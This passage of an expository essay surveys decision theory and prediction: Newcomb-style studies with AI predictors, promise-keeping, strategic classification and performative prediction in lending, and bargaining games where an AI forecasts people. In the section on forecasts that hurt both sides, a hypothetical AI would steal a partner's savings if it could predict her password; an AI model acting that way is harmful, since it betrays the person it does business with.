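Participants in Study 2 thought, on average, that the AI would match their choice about 62% of the time. With these sums, an evidential reasoner should prefer one box only if the accuracy is at least two-thirds. A participant with average beliefs should therefore have taken both boxes under any of the three decision theories, but over 40% of participants took only one.

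This doesn't show that all the one-boxers reasoned badly. Someone who thought the AI was 80% accurate had a good evidential reason to take one box, and an average can hide many such people. But if such people explained the result, one-boxers should have rated the AI as clearly more accurate than two-boxers did, and the two groups gave similar ratings. The ratings are also hard to compare with the two-thirds threshold, because people were asked how often the AI would match the choice they had just made, and the threshold applies only if the AI predicts both choices equally well. Someone who thinks it is right about 62% of one-boxers and 75% of two-boxers should value one-boxing at $1.86 and two-boxing at $1.75, even though 62% is below the threshold.

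Participants' explanations suggest that one-boxers had different reasons. One person assumed that the AI was highly accurate and decided to "suppress my desire for security and commit fully to Box B", which is close to what McClennen recommends. Another thought the AI would expect her to take the guaranteed dollar, so she did the opposite. If she was right about the AI, Box B was empty and she got nothing. Naito and Shirado's statistical model fits best with a mixture of causal and evidential reasoning, but they acknowledge that their data don't show whether an AI predictor makes evidential reasoning more common.

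### Five rounds, and a real forecast

Most of these participants chose only once, so we can learn little from them about whether people could keep to a policy. In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and learned the result of each. For half of them, the AI always predicted one-boxing, so the second box always held $3, and the share who one-boxed stayed about the same. Anyone in this group who one-boxed every time saw the AI predict correctly in every round and never found out that taking both boxes would have earned $4. For the other half, the AI always predicted two-boxing, so one-boxers won nothing. The share who one-boxed fell to 31% by the fifth round, still about twice the 15% who one-boxed with a random generator in Study 2. People seem to keep to a policy that a predictor rewards, and many drop one that it doesn't, but the evidence is weak because they played for only a few dollars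 over 15 minutes.

The AI's predictions were fixed, but their accuracy rose from 51% to 59% across the two groups as some people gave up one-boxing. An onlooker could easily have concluded that the AI was learning.

The robot in Study 1 followed people's cursors only for show, but cursor movements can help predict choices. In a mouse-tracking study, researchers forecast people's choices with 73% accuracy. A predictor that accurate would give an evidential reasoner enough reason to one-box even with Naito and Shirado's small prize. But cursor movements probably reveal a choice already under way, so they would be of little use to an agent that has to judge in January whether a customer will be honest in June.

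People who believe they are predictable might also find it harder to keep a resolution. In his annotated *Bibliography*, Holton discusses studies in which people cheated more after reading texts arguing that everything they do is determined in advance. He suggests they concluded that effort was futile. A customer who thinks the AI already knows she will pad her claim might likewise stop trying to be honest. However, Naito and Shirado found no link between people's views on free will and their choice of boxes.

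### Promises

People often keep their word even when they would gain by breaking it. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, let players send each other messages before a trust game, and those who made promises behaved more cooperatively. They argue that people do this to avoid the guilt of falling short of what they think others expect of them. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repeat of the experiment, which tested whether players had only been trying to look good to an onlooker. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the original. This gives some reason to expect people to be honest even when nobody will ever check their claims.

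*Why do people keep their promises* (Vanberg, 2008) disputes that guilt explains promise-keeping. Vanberg switched some players' partners after they had exchanged promises, so they had to decide how to treat a stranger who might be relying on someone else's promise. He found that changes in what people thought others expected could not explain the effect of promises, and concluded that people simply prefer to keep their own promises.

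The disagreement matters if the promise is made to an AI. A customer who keeps promises to avoid disappointing people may feel no guilt towards an AI claims agent, unless she thinks of the company's staff or other customers. If she cares about keeping her word for its own sake, it shouldn't matter who receives the promise. These experiments paired people with other people, so they can't show which motive would carry over to promises made to an AI.

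The form of the promise matters too. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced free messages with a ready-made promise that players could choose to send, and players behaved much as they did when they couldn't communicate at all. An insurer that has customers tick a box promising accuracy may therefore gain very little. It might do better to ask them to describe the damage and promise accuracy in their own words, which would also give the agent more evidence to judge them by.

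### Penalties and contracts

A person who doubts her own resolve can arrange a penalty for giving in. The son in Kavka's story suggests signing an agreement to donate everything to her least favorite political party if she doesn't drink the toxin. That would give her a reason to drink, so she could intend to, but the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements. People can usually make them in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of an employee who keeps putting off saving for retirement and signs up for automatic deductions, which she can stop only with a month's notice.

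Economists have tested contracts of this kind. In the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers an account where they could deposit their own money for six months. If a urine test then found no nicotine, the smokers got their money back. Otherwise, it went to charity. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who were offered the account were three percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who were not.

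This contract worked because there was something to test. The claimant could promise to pay the insurer a penalty for any false item, but no penalty will deter her if there is no chance that anyone will discover the lie. When someone could discover it, a contract has an advantage over a private resolution, because the agent can read the contract before deciding whether to trust her.

### Honesty held only for its rewards

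Habit and character can hold people to a policy without anyone checking. Holton's early-morning runner has forced herself out of bed so often that she now gets up without thought or willpower. A habit of filling in forms truthfully would similarly keep a claimant from considering whether to lie about the carpet. For when the

temptation does arise, Holton (2017) argues in *We don't torture* that moral resolutions help people resist the rationalizations it produces, and notes that people usually frame these resolutions in terms of acts such as torture, murder or theft. "I don't lie on forms" probably leaves a claimant less room to make excuses than a resolution to be honest whenever the insurer's trust is worth more than the lie.

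With that second resolution, her honesty depends entirely on the reward. An agent that could follow her reasoning would see that she will have no reason to be honest once she is on the fast track, and would ask for receipts. If the agent goes by her past claims instead, it can't distinguish her from a customer with scruples until they face a temptation that only one of them resists. The evidence on digital twins suggests that current systems mostly match new questions to what a person has already said or done, so many of them would probably fail to detect a policy held only for its rewards. A person with such a policy would also probably abandon it at the last claim, when they have no future reward to protect.

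A person doesn't need perfect willpower to benefit from a policy. In the example of the claimant with the $400 fast track and the $300 carpet, suppose the agent trusts always-honest people 75% of the time, never-honest people 25% of the time, and others in proportion to how often they are honest. The claimant can expect $300 if she is always honest and $175 if she always pads. If she means to be honest but pads one claim in five, the agent trusts her 65% of the time and she can expect $299. Her lapses cost her only $1 on average, though they also cost the insurer money. Being predicted therefore gives her good reason to become mostly honest, but hardly any reason to resist the last few temptations.

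Motives can also change with practice. Someone may start listing her losses accurately because it gets her paid sooner, and after ten years do it without thinking about the payment. An agent that followed her reasoning would then find no calculation about the fast track and would be right to trust her even with her last claim.

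## Credit scores, hiring filters and other predictions that people respond to

An insurer's agent that judges customers by how they write gives dishonest customers a reason to write like honest ones. Suppose the agent trusts 75% of honest customers and 25% of dishonest ones, the fast track is worth $400, and a lie pays only if the agent trusts the customer. Honest customers then average $300. Dishonest customers do as well only if a lie gains them another $800, since a quarter of $1,200 is $300. If they learn which questions make the agent suspicious and stop asking them, the agent may trust half of them. A lie then has to gain only $200, since half of $600 is $300. The insurer will probably notice its losses and change the agent, and customers will adjust again. Computer scientists have mostly studied such contests in lending, hiring and university admissions.

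### A published rule and the people who adapt to it

The standard model comes from *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), which begins with the finding that students whose parents own many books do better at school. An admissions office could use the number of books to predict success, but only until parents heard about it and bought "an attic full of unread books".

The game has two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury, the institution, publishes a rule for accepting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change her features before Jury applies it, but changes take money or effort. She makes one only if acceptance is worth more to her than the least money or effort that would secure it. Jury wants its decisions to match people's original features, so it has to work out how they will respond before it chooses the rule. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning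 that one side commits first and the other responds.

Suppose a lender wants to lend to people with true scores of 60 or more. A loan is worth 10 to each applicant. An applicant can raise her visible score at a cost of 0.5 a point, perhaps by opening credit cards she doesn't need, but this doesn't make her more likely to repay. She will therefore raise it by up to 20 points to get the loan, assuming she goes ahead even when she only breaks even.

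| Applicant's true score | If the bar is 60 | If the bar is 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Pays 5 and gets the loan | Gets no loan |
| 60 | Gets the loan free | Pays 10 and gets the loan |
| 70 | Gets the loan free | Pays 5 and gets the loan |
| 85 | Gets the loan free | Gets the loan free |

With the bar at 60, everyone with a true score of 40 or more gets a loan. With the bar at 80, only people with true scores of 60 or more do, so the lender makes no mistakes. But a qualified applicant at 60 now has to spend as much on raising her score as the loan is worth to her, and one at 70 has to spend half that. If nobody gamed the score, the lender could leave the bar at 60 and neither would have to spend anything. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) find in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* that conservative rules like this benefit the institution at the expense of the people it judges.

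The burden is heavier for people who have to pay more per point. Suppose two neighbors each have a true score of 65 and need 15 more points to get a loan. One pays the usual price, 7.50 in total, and gets the loan. The other would have to pay 1 a point, which comes to more than the loan is worth, so the lender turns her away even though she would have repaid.

People can respond to a rule by improving as well as by gaming it. Podimata, in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning*, contrasts a student who studies harder to get into a school with one who switches schools to improve her class rank. Only the first becomes a better candidate. If people in the lending example gained their points by paying off debts, which made them more likely to repay, the lender could leave the bar at 60 and gain good customers. A forecast of honesty can also lead to gaming or improvement. A customer who avoids suspicious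 questions is gaming the agent, while one who stops padding claims so that her record looks clean has become more honest.

Finding the best rule can also be very hard. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for cases like the books, where a change costs only the difference in price between two states. For more general costs, they prove that finding even a close approximation to the best rule is intractable under standard assumptions in computer science. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a rule that merely beats its close variants can be intractable too.

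### Rules that survive retraining

Many institutions train a model on past data, use it for a while and train it again on the results, without trying to work out how people will respond. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the model has changed those results. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. Strategic classification is a special case, in which the model changes people's features.

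A rule is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same rule back. It is performatively optimal if no other rule has a smaller error when each is judged on the data it would produce.

One of their examples, about a biased coin, shows the difference and works equally well with loans. Suppose half of all borrowers are risky and half are safe. If the bank's forecasts had no effect, 70% of the risky borrowers and 30% of the safe ones would default. But for every percentage point a forecast is above or below 50%, the actual default rate rises or falls by 0.2 points. The bank measures its error by squaring the gap between each forecast and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and repayment as 0.

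| Rule | Forecast for risky borrowers | Share who default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the old data | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

A bank that keeps retraining moves its forecast from 70% to 74%, then to 74.8%, and settles at 75%, where the forecast is exactly right. The optimal rule overstates the risk by almost seven points but has a smaller error, because extreme forecasts make outcomes more certain. More of the risky borrowers default, and more of the safe ones repay. A bank that cares only about its measured error would therefore benefit from pushing some customers into default.

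In the example with the bar, 80 is the optimal rule. It is also stable if everyone buys points whenever it is worthwhile, because nobody then has a visible score between 60 and 80, and the lender finds no mistakes in its data. Suppose instead that one applicant in ten never buys points, true scores are evenly spread, and both kinds of mistake cost the lender the same. If the lender can find out how the people it turned away would have done, it will see that those with scores between 60 and 80 would have repaid, so retraining lowers the bar to 60. People with true scores from 40 up then buy just enough points to reach 60. The next retraining raises the bar slightly, and they buy more points to reach it. Once the bar passes 70, most of the people crowded at it are qualified. The lender then expects to gain more by admitting the applicants below the bar who never buy points, so it lowers the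 bar to 60 and the cycle repeats.

The bar of 80 is still optimal in this case, but a lender that only retrains won't stay there. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) proves more generally that the desirable stable rules in the standard model disappear if any fraction of people, however small, doesn't respond strategically.

In *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025) also find cycles, in a model where many lenders and applicants gradually switch to whatever has been working for others. Lenders usually drift towards strict standards that place a heavy burden on applicants. Better detection of fake information reduces that burden. Telling rejected applicants how they could genuinely improve can also reduce it, though strict lenders that do this may go through cycles of leniency,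 faking and renewed strictness. Retraining faster can make things worse, since most unqualified applicants may end up faking their information.

### Where this resembles Newcomb's problem

An applicant who changes her features before the lender scores them influences the lender's decision through ordinary causation. If she raises her visible score by ten points, the higher score gets her the loan. Followers of causal, evidential and functional decision theory all take that effect into account. But people can respond this way only if they expect the classification and act before it happens. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) therefore applies its model to continuing choices, such as paying taxes, and excludes fixed facts, such as a past criminal record.

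This case resembles Newcomb's problem because of how the lender chose the bar. A person with a true score of 70 sees a bar of 80, pays 5 to reach it and gets a loan worth 10. That is her best choice, since otherwise she gets nothing. But the lender set the bar at 80 because it predicted that people like her would buy points. If it had predicted that they never would, the bar would be 60 and she would get the loan without paying for points. As in Newcomb's problem, the prediction has already been made and the extra step pays regardless of what the prediction was based on, yet people who would never take that step end up richer.

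Newcomb's predictor studied the chooser, so if her disposition had been different, the prediction would have been too. The lender set one cutoff for perhaps 100,000 applicants and would have set the same one whatever it expected of any single applicant. An applicant can also see the cutoff before she acts, so her choice gives her no new evidence about it, and if she follows EDT, she buys the points.

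Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, provide a way to state this precisely. In the usual mathematical model of a learning agent, a reward depends on the agent's situation and on what it does. In their Newcomblike decision processes, the reward can also depend directly on the agent's policy, including the probability it gives to acts it doesn't end up choosing. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. The box holds 10 if it is full, and the sure amount is 5. The expected rewards are:

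- for the act of one-boxing, 10p
- for the act of two-boxing, 10p + 5
- for the policy as a whole, 5 + 5p

Two-boxing is better by 5 at every value of p, yet the best policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10 instead of 5. Bell and colleagues prove that a common type of learning program can't settle on that policy if it keeps trying both acts. It estimates the value of each act and shifts towards the better one, so it can settle only on a policy whose acts are the best ones given that policy. The only such policy in this problem is to take both boxes every time.

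Whether the credit example fits this model depends on who counts as the agent. A single applicant should buy the points, because the bar is fixed for her. But the bar does depend on the policy of applicants as a group, and a policy of buying points costs them money. A single agent can also be in the group's position if it acts often enough. Bell and colleagues give the example of a company whose self-driving cars are known to be careful, so other drivers cut them off. An AI assistant that filled in loan applications for a million people would also have to consider how lenders would respond to its policy. Bell and colleagues think most real situations are only partly Newcomblike.

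### Outguessing other applicants, and acting together

An applicant might try to do better by looking further ahead than everyone else. If a hiring filter rewards certain keywords, other people will soon add them to their résumés, and the next version of the filter may ignore them, so she could use different words now. Zhu, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2025) analyze this kind of reasoning in *Look-Ahead Reasoning on Learning Platforms*. A level-1 thinker responds to the current model. A level-2 thinker assumes that everyone else is at level 1, works out how the model would change after retraining, and responds to the retrained model. Higher levels continue in the same way.

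They prove that deeper thinking brings no lasting gain, because once the model stops changing, there is no next version to anticipate. With more high-level thinkers, the model settles sooner but in the same place, and everyone ends up exactly as well off as if they had all been at level 1. The proof assumes that the institution's measure of error varies smoothly and that people don't react too strongly to changes in the model, so it doesn't cover a lender with an all-or-nothing cutoff. The result still suggests that an applicant who outguesses others should expect only a temporary advantage.

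People who act together can do better, because they can change what the model learns. Suppose a delivery company predicts how long each trip should take and penalizes couriers who take longer. One courier who slows down only damages her own record. If all of them take ten minutes longer, the retrained model predicts ten more minutes for every trip. Zhu and colleagues show that the gain from coordination can be arbitrarily large when people control the outcomes that the model learns from. The coordination needn't be honest, and it can hurt others, such as customers who wait longer for their deliveries.

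Coordinating doesn't help when the two sides want exactly the same thing, because acting separately is then already best, or when their interests are exactly opposed. In simulations with credit data and opposed interests, members of a coordinating group did best when the group was tiny, because the lender's model responded more to a larger group. When members used a strategy designed for 30% of the population, each did worse once the group grew beyond that size, because together they pushed the model past the result they wanted.

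### Whether an applicant can count on others to reason as she does

A follower of FDT might hope to get the benefits of coordination without an organizer. She asks what would happen if her decision procedure told her not to buy points. If all 100,000 applicants used that procedure and the lender knew it, the bar would be 60. So she might refuse to buy any, because she thinks she is in effect choosing for everyone who reasons as she does.

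The lender's best cutoff depends on how many applicants refuse to buy points, as she does. If scores are evenly spread and both kinds of mistake cost the lender the same, the best cutoff stays at 80 until more than half of applicants refuse. If a third refuse for her reasons and everyone else buys, the cutoff is still 80. With a true score of 70, she gets no loan and misses the net gain of 5 she would have made by buying points.

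She has little reason to expect a majority. FDT links her choice only to those of people working through the same computation. Other applicants may copy a friend, follow a credit-repair firm's advice or never find out where the bar is. Podimata notes that people seldom have full information about the rules institutions apply to them. Someone who has never heard of buying points won't buy them, and neither will the follower of FDT, but the first person's behavior doesn't depend on how the follower of FDT reasons.

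Another problem is that lowering the bar requires restraint from people who wouldn't benefit. A person with a true score of 70 who buys points does the lender no harm, because she would have repaid anyway. The lender sets the bar at 80 because people with true scores between 40 and 60 would buy their way over a lower one. Those people get no loan whether everyone games the score or nobody does, so someone who knows that her true score is 50 gains nothing from a policy of restraint, even if they all follow FDT.

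She could have a reason not to game her score if she judged policies as Demski does in the bomb case, by the probabilities from before she learned her situation. If people's true scores are spread evenly from 40 to 80, a policy of never gaming is worth an average of 5 to each person when everyone follows it, and a policy of gaming is worth 2.5. But someone who knows her true score is 50 has to give up a possible loan for a benefit she would have had if her score had been different.

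An explicit agreement doesn't require people to reason alike, but it faces the same conflict. Once the bar is at 60, the person at 50 can gain a net 5 by breaking the agreement. The qualified applicants could pay people like her to keep it. In this example, a bar of 60 saves applicants with true scores between 60 and 80 an average of 5 each, and those between 40 and 60 would give up an average of 5 each by not gaming it. The savings would only just cover the payments, leaving nothing to fund checks that people kept their word.

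### How people behave when an AI assesses them

Real applicants don't respond to rules as precisely as those in the example. If they did, credit scores would bunch up at any well-known cutoff, with a gap just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues point to US credit scores from 2003, which showed no bunching at 620, the score many lenders required for their best loans. The researchers did find bunching in New York's high school exit exams, but the teachers grading them had caused it by lifting students just over the pass mark, and it disappeared after grading reforms. Sharp bunching seems to require people who know the rule exactly and can control the score.

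People who know a rule don't always find the best response to it. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, showed 100 people the true weights that an AI system gave to parts of a college application, such as the résumé and the interview. Participants had to advise a relative on how to divide ten hours of preparation among the parts. When the parts had similar weights, 35 of 52 people found the best answer. When the weights were unequal, only 6 of 48 did, and most of the others gave too little time to the most important part. Even people who want to game a rule and can see it in full often respond in different ways, so a follower of FDT has another reason not to assume that others will do as she does.

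More often, people have to guess what an AI system rewards. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, and found that people present themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they think an AI is assessing them. In one study, people rated on a seven-point scale how analytically they approach tasks. Their ratings averaged 5.42 with no assessor, 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with an AI. If an employer had required a score above 6, 27% of participants would have got the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment.

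The cause seems to be a belief that AI favors analytical people. The effect reversed when Goergen and colleagues asked participants to think of reasons an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition. They also surveyed 1,421 real job applicants who had taken a game-based assessment. Those who suspected an algorithm was more involved reported adapting their behavior more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

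These results count somewhat against the idea that people become more candid when an AI judges them. Participants' descriptions of themselves moved further from those they gave when nobody was judging. But the AI was supposedly selecting candidates, and nobody had told participants that it rewarded honesty. An insurer that wants its claims agent to encourage honest claims may have to tell customers that the agent looks for honesty. Customers will then also try to look honest.

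People may put in a different kind of effort as well. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 people to write captions for 20 images, with a bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. Half knew that ChatGPT would choose the winners, and half knew that a person would. Those with the AI judge wrote longer captions, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, but spent less time on each. For a given length, their captions were worse, whether graduate students or an AI graded them. Participants with the AI judge were also almost twice as likely to paste text from elsewhere, which the rules didn't forbid.

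*Beyond Rational Illusion* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) argues that a lender can err in two ways if it assumes that applicants calculate perfectly. It may guard against gaming that never happens. A person with a true score of 70 who dislikes paying up front, or thinks she has no chance, doesn't buy points, so a bar of 80 shuts her out. Or the lender may guard too little, because people who fear rejection or overrate their chances spend more on points than the loan is worth. Someone with a true score of 55 who spends 12.50 on 25 points also reaches the bar of 80.

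Jagadeesan and colleagues find that the best bar is lower when the lender allows for applicants who respond imprecisely than when it assumes they all calculate perfectly. In the example, the best bar would be 60 if more than half of the applicants never bought points. People who refrain out of ignorance or inertia help lower the bar as much as people who refrain on principle, because the lender doesn't need to know their reasons.

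## Who gains in bargaining when one side can predict the other

A lender sets one cutoff for 100,000 applicants, but an AI system that bargains with people one at a time can base each offer on a forecast of what that person will do. The better predictor sometimes gets the worse deal, because an AI that predicts someone will be stubborn may do best by giving in.

### The paradox of omniscience

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Each ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The person's payoff comes first in each cell.

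| | AI swerves | AI goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Person swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Person goes straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the AI foresees the person's move perfectly and makes its best reply, and she knows this. If she swerves, the AI goes straight and she gets 2. If she goes straight, the AI swerves and she gets 4. She therefore goes straight, and the AI gets 2, less than the 3 it would have got if both had swerved. If she didn't know the AI could foresee her move, she wouldn't have this reason to go straight.

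There are 78 basic games in which two players have two options each and rank all four outcomes without ties. In *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983), the political scientist Steven Brams identifies six, including Chicken, in which the person facing an omniscient player gets her best outcome while the omniscient player does worse. Brams calls this the paradox of omniscience and adds that the loss may result from knowing the future.

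The AI doesn't have to be omniscient. If it is right with probability a, the person can expect:

- from going straight, 4a + 1(1 − a) = 1 + 3a
- from swerving, 2a + 3(1 − a) = 3 − a

Going straight is better for her than swerving once the AI's accuracy, a, exceeds one half. At 90% accuracy, going straight gives her an average payoff of 3.7, and swerving gives her 2.1. But the threshold depends on how bad a crash is. If a crash were worth −95 to her instead of 1, going straight would be better only if the AI were right more than 98% of the time.

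*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses a bargaining version of Newcomb's problem in which a person and an AI each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives the number they wrote in dollars, and otherwise neither receives anything. The person reasons that the AI will foresee whatever she writes, so she writes 9 and the AI writes 1. She can't simulate the AI, but she only needs to know that it can simulate her and that it prefers $1 to nothing. If she is choosing between 5 and 9, and the AI writes 5 when it predicts 5 and 1 when it predicts 9, then writing 9 earns her more on average as long as the AI is right more than 56% of the time.

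A reader in the online discussion *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that a rock on the gas pedal can beat any intelligent driver at Chicken. Brams thinks the predictor can escape this disadvantage if the rules let players keep moving after their first choices. Jordan (2023) disagrees, arguing in *Game theory and omniscience* that the paradox cannot be resolved in normal games.

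### When foresight brings about cooperation

Brams and Kilgour (2017), in *Stabilizing Unstable Outcomes in Prediction Games*, examine the 57 basic games in which no outcome is best for both players. They find that in eight of these games, imperfect predictions, if accurate enough, lead the players to a cooperative outcome they would otherwise miss.

One of their examples is the 2015 dispute over whether Iran would develop nuclear weapons and whether Israel would attack its facilities. They assume that Iran ranked the outcomes like this:

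| | Israel doesn't attack | Israel attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Iran doesn't develop weapons | 3 | 1 |
| Iran develops weapons | 4 | 2 |

Iran does better by developing weapons whatever Israel does, and Israel's best response is to attack, so standard game theory predicts that Iran will develop weapons and Israel will attack. Suppose instead that Israel can forecast Iran's choice with accuracy p and attacks only if it expects weapons. Iran's expected payoff is then 1 + 2p if it holds back and 4 − 2p if it develops weapons, so it should hold back if p is above 75%. Both countries prefer no weapons and no attack to an attack on a weapons program.

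The general threshold is D/(D + E). D is how much better off the predicted player is when she defects and the predictor trusts her than when she cooperates and it doesn't trust her. E is how much better off she is cooperating than defecting when the predictor correctly predicts her choice. For Iran, D is 3 and E is 1. For the insurance claimant with a $400 fast track and a $300 carpet, D is $700 and E is $400, so the threshold is 64%, the same figure the honesty condition gives.

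The historical evidence is weak, since Brams and Kilgour themselves chose how each side ranks the outcomes and only presume that Israel had good intelligence. The Cuban missile crisis shows how much their conclusions depend on these rankings. Many analysts model the crisis as Chicken. If they were right, and if the United States were known for its foresight, the Soviet Union should have kept its missiles in Cuba and waited for the Americans to back down. Brams and Kilgour argue from the Kennedy brothers' statements that the United States would have preferred an air strike to letting the missiles stay. With those preferences, foresight helps the predictor. Foresight hurts the predictor in Chicken because its best reply to stubbornness is to yield, but in these eight games its best reply to bad behavior is to punish it.

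### A trust game in which forecasts cost money

So far, the predictor has got its forecast for free and always used it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) lets the predictor decide whether to pay for a forecast. In its example, a person can pay to simulate a company's AI before trusting it with her savings. The same numbers work with the roles reversed.

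Suppose an AI system is deciding whether to entrust $100,000 to a trader named Bob. If Bob is honest, they make a profit of $50,000 and split it. If he cheats, he keeps all $150,000. If the AI turns him down, neither gains anything. Without a forecast of Bob's choice, the AI turns him down, because he does better by cheating once he has the money.

Now suppose the AI can pay $7,000 for a perfect forecast of what Bob will do. It would be convenient if the AI always paid and Bob was always honest. But an AI that was sure of Bob's honesty would save the $7,000 and trust him unchecked, and then he would gain by cheating. The two can settle on a mixture instead:

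- Bob cheats 7% of the time. Trusting him unchecked then costs the AI an average of $7,000 in stolen money, the same as the forecast, so it is willing to do either.
- The AI buys the forecast five times in six. A plan to cheat then earns Bob $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, which is what honesty earns him.

The AI gains $16,250 on average and Bob gains $25,000, while neither would gain anything without forecasts. They may still fail to reach this result, because another stable outcome is that Bob is mostly dishonest and the AI turns him down without checking.

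Cheaper forecasts don't make the AI check more often. If a forecast cost $1,000, the AI would still buy it five times in six, but Bob would cheat only 1% of the time. The AI's average gain would rise to $23,750 and Bob's would stay at $25,000. If a forecast cost more than $20,000, the AI would do better to turn Bob down. Bob therefore wants the price to be low enough that the AI will deal with him, but any further fall benefits only the AI.

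Kovařík and colleagues prove that when a lack of trust in the predicted player is the only obstacle to cooperation, both sides can do better with forecasts than without them, as long as forecasting takes few enough resources.

A company writes its AI's code before anyone simulates it, so it can change the simulation's result by changing the code. But when the roles are reversed, Bob can still change his mind after the forecast, as the translator can. The mixture therefore describes him only if he decides beforehand how he will act and can stick to it, or if he follows functional decision theory.

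### Forecasts that help one side or neither

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, forecasting can only help the predictor. Kovařík and colleagues give a guessing game as an example. A person picks a number from 1 to 10, say, and the AI wins $1 if it guesses the number and loses $1 if it doesn't. The AI loses 80 cents per round on average without a forecast, but wins $1 every time if it has a free and perfect one. Matching pennies is the same kind of game.

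In another of their games, the ability to predict helps only the person being predicted. The payoffs fit a phone company whose AI decides whether to offer a customer a discount. She can either do nothing or go to the trouble of getting a rival offer. Her payoff is listed first.

| | No discount | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Customer stays put | 1, 2 | 3, 0 |
| Customer lines up a rival | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

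If the company can't predict whether a customer will arrange to switch to a rival, she doesn't bother, because arranging it is trouble whatever the company decides. Knowing this, the company offers no discount, so her payoff is 1 and the company's is 2. If the company can predict her behavior, she arranges to switch. The company foresees that it would lose her without a discount, so it offers one, and her payoff is 2 and the company's is 1. The company might therefore prefer not to have the ability to predict. But when it deals with any particular customer, a free forecast can only help it choose, so it has no reason to ignore one.

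Both sides can also lose when one can predict the other. Suppose an AI and a woman could earn $100 each from a joint business, and she would keep her share in an account with a four-letter password. The AI would steal her money if it could predict the password, but otherwise it wouldn't risk a guess, because a wrong one would bring a severe penalty. If she knows it can predict the password, she will decline to join the business, and each will miss out on $100. Some people may similarly avoid an AI claims agent or adviser that could help them, because they fear what else it might work out about them.

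In other games, both players do best when using a forecast takes some resources, but not too many. Kovařík and colleagues prove that determining whether forecasts would benefit both players in an arbitrary game is computationally intractable under standard assumptions.

### People who leave their honesty to chance

With a perfect forecast, the AI knows exactly what Bob will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers forecasts that give only the odds, because the final choice depends on something random that the predictor can't foresee.

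In one version of the trust game, if the AI trusts Bob and he is honest, each earns $20,000. If he cheats, the AI loses $100,000 and he gains the same amount. The AI can pay $2,000 for a forecast of how likely Bob is to be honest. If Bob is certain to be honest, he will be tempted to become 99% honest, since an AI that sees a 1% risk will still trust him. He can keep lowering his honesty for the same reason until it is just over 83%, where the AI barely breaks even by trusting him. But then the AI can't recover the $2,000 it paid for the forecast, so it won't buy one. Without a forecast, Bob does best by cheating, so the AI turns him down and neither side gains anything.

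The 2024 paper proves that forecasts of this kind can't help in any game where the predicted player can respond to what the predictor does. The result applies to the translator and the claimant, who both act after the AI has trusted them.

It is less clear how far this applies to real people. Most people are bad at choosing randomly on purpose, and few would calculate how dishonest they could become before an AI stopped trusting them. But if small accidents sway some choices, as Neal argues, an AI could give only odds for those choices, even if no one was trying to be unpredictable.

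The AI can protect itself if it can trust Bob partially without his knowing. In the paper's example, partial trust earns each side $10,000 if Bob is honest and costs the AI only $25,000 if he cheats. Once Bob's honesty falls below about 88%, the AI prefers partial trust. That is worse for Bob, so he has a reason to stay above 88%, where full trust earns the AI almost $6,000 on average, enough to pay for the forecast. He still cheats outright now and then, but less often when forecasts are cheaper. An insurer could try something similar by paying a claim at once without saying whether it will audit the claim later.

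A forecast that gives only odds can be better than a perfect one when privacy matters. In the password example, the AI would learn that the person picks her password at random, which doesn't help it steal anything, so the joint business can go ahead.

### Whether the AI has to give way

The person who goes straight in Chicken relies on the AI to make its best reply. Kovařík and colleagues assume throughout that it will, and they acknowledge that this assumption somewhat limits how widely their results apply.

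An AI may fail to use what it can predict. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) tests an AI system, Jev, on simple games against a rational opponent. Asked separately, Jev could often predict what the opponent would do. But when it had to choose its own move in a single step, it played as if the opponent acted at random. In the games designed to expose this mistake, it chose correctly only 33% of the time. When a program first asked Jev for a prediction and added it to the description of the game, its accuracy rose to 94%. When its prediction was wrong, Jev still made the best reply to that prediction in 24 of 26 cases. A driver who goes straight because he expects the AI to predict this and swerve is therefore relying on the AI having been built to use its predictions.

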